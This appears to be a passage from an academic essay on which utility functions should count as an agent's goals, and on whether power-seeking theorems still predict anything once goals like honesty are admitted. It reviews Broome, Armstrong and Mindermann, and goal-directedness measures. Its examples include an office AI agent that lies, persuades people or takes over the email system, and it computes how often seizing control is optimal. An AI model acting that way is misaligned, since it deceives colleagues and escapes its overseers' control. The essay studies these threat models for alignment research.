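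A utility function over trajectories can't capture some goals about conduct, even if each trajectory includes a full record of acts. Suppose an agent wants to choose between two equally good applicants by tossing a coin, because that is fair. As in Gallow's small world decisions, leaving the choice to chance can't be strictly best unless the trajectory records the toss as well as who got the job.

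### Differences that it is rational to care about

We could instead limit how finely anyone may divide outcomes. The philosopher John Broome proposed in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that two outcomes count as different if and only if someone could rationally prefer one to the other because of how they differ.

In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) discusses Broome's example of Maurice. Maurice would rather stay home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay home, because staying home would then be cowardly. His preferences stop being circular if "staying home" and "staying home out of cowardice" are different outcomes. Broome allows this distinction if staying home really would be cowardly, since that makes the outcome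 worse. He worried that without some such limit, anyone could excuse any circle of preferences by splitting an outcome.

The rule seems to give the results we want for AI. Nobody has a reason to prefer one random sequence of twitches to another, so all such sequences count as the same outcome, and no utility function can rank the robot's own sequence above the others. But it seems rational to care whether you or somebody else told a lie, so not lying still counts as a goal.

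The difficulty is deciding what it is rational to care about. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome describes a Humean as someone who thinks no preference is irrational on its own, not even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of your little finger. A moderate Humean adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational. Broome argues that this position is unstable, because consistency requirements rule out no combination of preferences unless it is irrational to care about some differences between outcomes, and a Humean can't say that caring about any difference is irrational.

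The argument about power has the same problem, because it is supposed to apply to agents with almost any final goal. One of its examples is Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. If the rule counts only differences that a sensible person might care about, it may treat 32 and 33 paperclips as the same outcome and so exclude this agent. If it counts any difference that some possible agent might care about, it doesn't exclude the twitches.

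Perhaps the agent should decide which descriptions of outcomes are legitimate. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, argues that decision theory assumes outcomes already include everything relevant to the agent. A separate theory is then needed to determine which descriptions are legitimate.

Filipović thinks that letting the agent decide which outcomes count as different rules out too few preferences. He imagines an investor, Herb, who wants only a high return but hates buying Fiat shares when the alternative is Volkswagen and likes buying them when the alternative is Renault. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He counts buying Fiat shares as a different outcome depending on the alternative, so by his own standard his preferences aren't circular. Because the agent uses the same interests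 to distinguish outcomes and to rank them, it will rarely find its own preferences inconsistent.

An outside standard can be strict enough, but it is hard to apply. Suppose Maurice would spend his evening at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so if he had just turned down a trip to real ones. We can't tell whether feeling silly counts as a relevant difference unless we already know whether it is reasonable for him to rank this evening differently from one where he hadn't turned down a trip. But we were supposed to use the rule to decide that.

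Filipović suggests that we stop splitting outcomes and accept that requirements like transitivity apply only in some domains. We could then require an AI that trades shares to have transitive preferences about money, without requiring the same of an agent that cares how it behaves. This seems sensible, but it gives up on finding one theorem that covers both agents.

### Simplicity

Counting only simple utility functions as goals would still include the policy-matching function of any simple policy that we can build, because that function is almost as simple as the policy. If a robot's program fits on a chip, we can write its policy-matching function by adding an instruction to give 1 for whatever the program does and 0 for anything else. One could base this restriction on the argument that arbitrary policies need impossibly large lookup tables, but that argument is about which policies we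 can build.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) made this precise in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, where they asked whether an AI could learn what people want by watching what they do. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns reward functions into policies. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits the person's policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. People don't always plan well, so an observer knows neither *p* nor *R*.

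One pair that always fits combines the policy-matching reward with a greedy planner, which takes whichever act has the highest immediate reward. To see that this pair is nearly as simple as any other, let *K* be the length of the shortest program that produces something, and start with the simplest pair that fits. Running its planner on its reward function gives the policy. A few more lines of code turn the policy into a policy-matching reward and attach the greedy planner. So

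*K*(greedy planner, policy-matching reward) ≤ *K*(simplest pair that fits) + *c*,

where *c* is the length of the extra code. (An odd enough programming language could make *c* large, so they assume a reasonable one.)

We also can't use simplicity to determine whether an agent wants something or wants to avoid it. Reversing the sign of the reward function and having the planner reverse it back leaves the policy unchanged and barely lengthens the program. If an agent never lies, the hypothesis that it wants to lie as much as possible and always fails is therefore almost as simple as the hypothesis that it wants to avoid lying and succeeds.

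Armstrong and Mindermann argue, though they don't prove, that the accounts people would find reasonable are more complex than these trivial ones. For example, people change how much they will pay for things after seeing irrelevant digits from their social security numbers, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of what people want has to separate this bias from their real tastes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what people want or how they plan, and can't infer these assumptions from behavior.

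Simplicity can still be useful if we also assume that the planner is good at looking many steps ahead. Under that assumption, "win at chess" is a much shorter description of a strong program's play than a complete list of its moves. But we still don't know whether most simple utility functions favor power, since the attempt to show this by counting permuted variants failed.

### Whether a goal predicts better than a rule

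In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg compare two ways of predicting a system. One treats it as a device that follows a rule linking what it observes to what it does. The other treats it as an agent that pursues a goal, with occasional mistakes. If the two are equally likely at the start, then

*P*(agent | behavior) = *M*g / (*M*g + *M*d),

where *M*g is the probability of the observed acts, averaged over possible goals, and *M*d is their probability averaged over possible rules. In the general version, shorter descriptions get more weight, so a rule that takes ℓ bits to write down has a weight of 2^(−ℓ).

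"Agents and Devices: A Relative Definition of Agency" tests a simplified version of its method for telling agents from devices on a triangle moving around a grid with four colored balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were over 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were over 900 to one that it was an agent. It was still classified as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough.

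These tests allowed only four goals, one for each balloon, so no policy-matching function could affect the results. The general version allows any utility function over histories. Suppose the shortest rule for a robot takes 100 bits and its policy-matching function takes 110. Both predict the robot perfectly, so if we compare just these two descriptions, the odds are 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to one, that the robot is a device. With a difference of one bit, the odds would be two to one.

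Orseau and colleagues also noticed that almost anything may look like an agent if rules lose weight for taking a long time to compute but agents lose none for planning. They suggest giving a utility function of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) instead. The odds in the example then rise to 2¹²⁰ to one in favor of a device. Even with this penalty, a system can be classed as an agent if its goal is much shorter than the corresponding rule. For example, the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a long list of numbers, but the goal of winning can be stated in a few words.

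This test excludes policy-matching functions, but it also tends not to count honesty as a goal. The triangle was classified as a device when it followed the walls, because "turn when there is a wall in front" explains as much as "it wants to avoid walls". In the same way, "don't say what you believe is false" explains as much as "it wants not to lie now". But an agent that wants as few lies as possible in the whole office may lie, persuade people or take over the email system, depending on what works, and one short goal explains all of this more simply than a long list of rules. So the test tends to recognize promotional goals and to treat simple constraints as rules.

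MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much a utility function helps us predict a policy, compared with guessing at random. For a policy π and a utility function *U*, the score is

MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ (log π′(act) − log(1/*n*)) ].

Here *n* is the number of available acts, and the sum runs over the agent's choices. Each π′ is the most random policy that achieves some particular expected utility, so using π′ requires no assumption about the agent except how well it does by *U*. E is the average over what the agent actually does.

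In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, while guessing has −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always goes away from it, because assuming that it wants to avoid cheese predicts its behavior just as well.

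A policy-matching function gets the maximum score on this measure. For a robot with three possible movements and a fixed policy, that score is 10 × log 3, or about 11, over ten steps. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions if the class of utility functions is broad enough. They avoid this by measuring a policy only with respect to things other than its actions, such as the state of the world.

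That creates a problem for honesty. Suppose a colleague will end the day misled whether or not the agent lies to her. If we measure the agent only against how many people end up misled, refusing to lie scores 0, because the agent's choice doesn't change that number. If we add a variable for whether the agent lied, a consistent refusal scores log 2, or 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two acts. But then we could just as well add a variable for whether the robot's movement matched the output of its random number generator.

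Constraints also score low because they rule out so few actions. Suppose an agent chooses one of ten statements to make, nine of them true, and always chooses a true one. Knowing that it won't lie rules out only one statement, so the score is log(10/9), or about 0.11, compared with a maximum of log 10, or about 2.3. MacDermott and colleagues saw a similar effect in a grid world. When they enlarged the area that counted as the goal, a policy that reached it optimally scored lower for having that goal, because more policies would have reached it anyway.

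*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids policy-matching functions by fixing the task in advance. It compares what a model achieves with what it could achieve by fully using its abilities. A model that is bad at measuring blocks can still get the full score of 1 if it builds the best tower it can. We could test honesty this way, but only after deciding that honesty is the task.

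*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that when goal-directedness is measured against candidate utility functions, a good score shows that the behavior is close to maximizing some function, but not that this function is the agent's own.

### Goals that the agent represents

We could count only utility functions that the agent itself represents and uses to choose. The twitching robot doesn't meet this requirement, because nothing in its random number generator or motors represents the policy-matching function. An honest agent does meet it if something inside the agent tracks whether it is about to lie and causes it to refuse. By looking inside, we might also learn whether the agent cares about its own lies or everyone's, even if it has never faced a case where the two concerns would lead it to act differently.

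One drawback of this restriction is that a system can be very capable without representing a goal in this way. AlphaGo's policy network might have no internal description of winning that it uses to choose each move, but it is still hard to beat. A similar system that ran a company might gain power just as effectively, but the restriction would exclude it from the argument.

It is also hard to find out what a system represents. According to MacDermott and colleagues, reverse-engineering a network might show which variables its goals concern, and the answer might hold up better in new situations than one based on behavior. But in 2024 they considered this research to be at an early stage. They hoped to apply their measure to utility functions defined on a network's hidden states, the numbers it computes between input and output. The trivial result could also occur with these functions, because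 a language model's hidden states contain information about what it has just written.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behavior with probes of what a model represents. The paper accepts that behavior alone can identify an agent's goal in principle, if the agent is optimal and generalizes perfectly, and if the observer can see everything and design new environments for the agent. But these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built from language models.

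*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more skeptical. It argues that looking inside a system doesn't give us an objective measure of goal-directedness either, because we only learn how well a formal model fits the system. Even so, fewer models fit both the internals and the behavior than fit the behavior alone. A policy-matching function that merely copies the agent's outputs would usually not fit the internals.

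### Whether any restriction escapes the dilemma

Under these proposals, a restriction tight enough to make the theorems predictive again may exclude the non-promotional goals that recasting was meant to cover, but loosening it to include those goals may leave the theorems without any predictions.

| What counts as a goal | Robot's policy-matching function | Goal of not lying | Do most remaining functions favor power? |
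|---|---|---|---|
| Functions of coarse states | excluded | excluded, unless states show who lied | often |
| Functions of states and acts | admitted | admitted | not from counting alone |
| Broome's rule, by people's standards | excluded | admitted | depends on which differences count |
| Broome's rule, by the agent's standards | can be admitted | admitted | not from counting alone |
| Simple functions | admitted if the policy is simple | admitted | unknown |
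| Functions that predict better than a rule | excluded, with a heavy enough penalty | often excluded | unknown |
| Functions the agent represents | excluded | admitted if represented | depends on what agents represent |

Broome's rule, applied with people's standards of what is rational to care about, comes closest to escaping this problem. In the off/on example, "on" was best with probability 1/2 when every command counted, even those sent after "off". If we decide that it isn't rational to care about commands that have no effect, the four histories after "off" become one outcome, the four after "on" stay separate, and the probability rises to 4/5.

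This can work for other kinds of power too. Suppose the office agent sends three commands, each with two settings, and the third controls whether a colleague's email goes out. The third command does nothing unless the agent has taken control of the email system. If we count every command, eight histories follow either choice. If we ignore commands that do nothing, eight outcomes follow taking control and four follow declining, so taking control is best with probability 8/12, or 2/3.

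The rule can still admit honesty if it treats a lie that somebody hears as different from a true statement, even when the same number of people end up misled. So the dilemma can in principle be avoided, because a class of utility functions can include the goal of not lying, exclude twitching for its own sake, and still mostly favor power.

But this doesn't help someone who wants to apply the theorem to an honest agent. The agent's own utility function still ranks the options equally, and the probabilities of 4/5 and 2/3 come from other functions in the class. The theorem is about most functions, so it allows exceptions, and the honest agent is one of them. We would have a reason to expect the agent to seek power only if we didn't know its goal and thought it was equally likely to have any goal in the class.

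Looking for goals that the agent represents is another way to avoid the dilemma, because it doesn't require a count. If we found that an agent represents its own lies and refuses because of them, we could work out directly whether taking control would serve that goal. We could do the same if it represented everyone's lies, though the answer would be more worrying.
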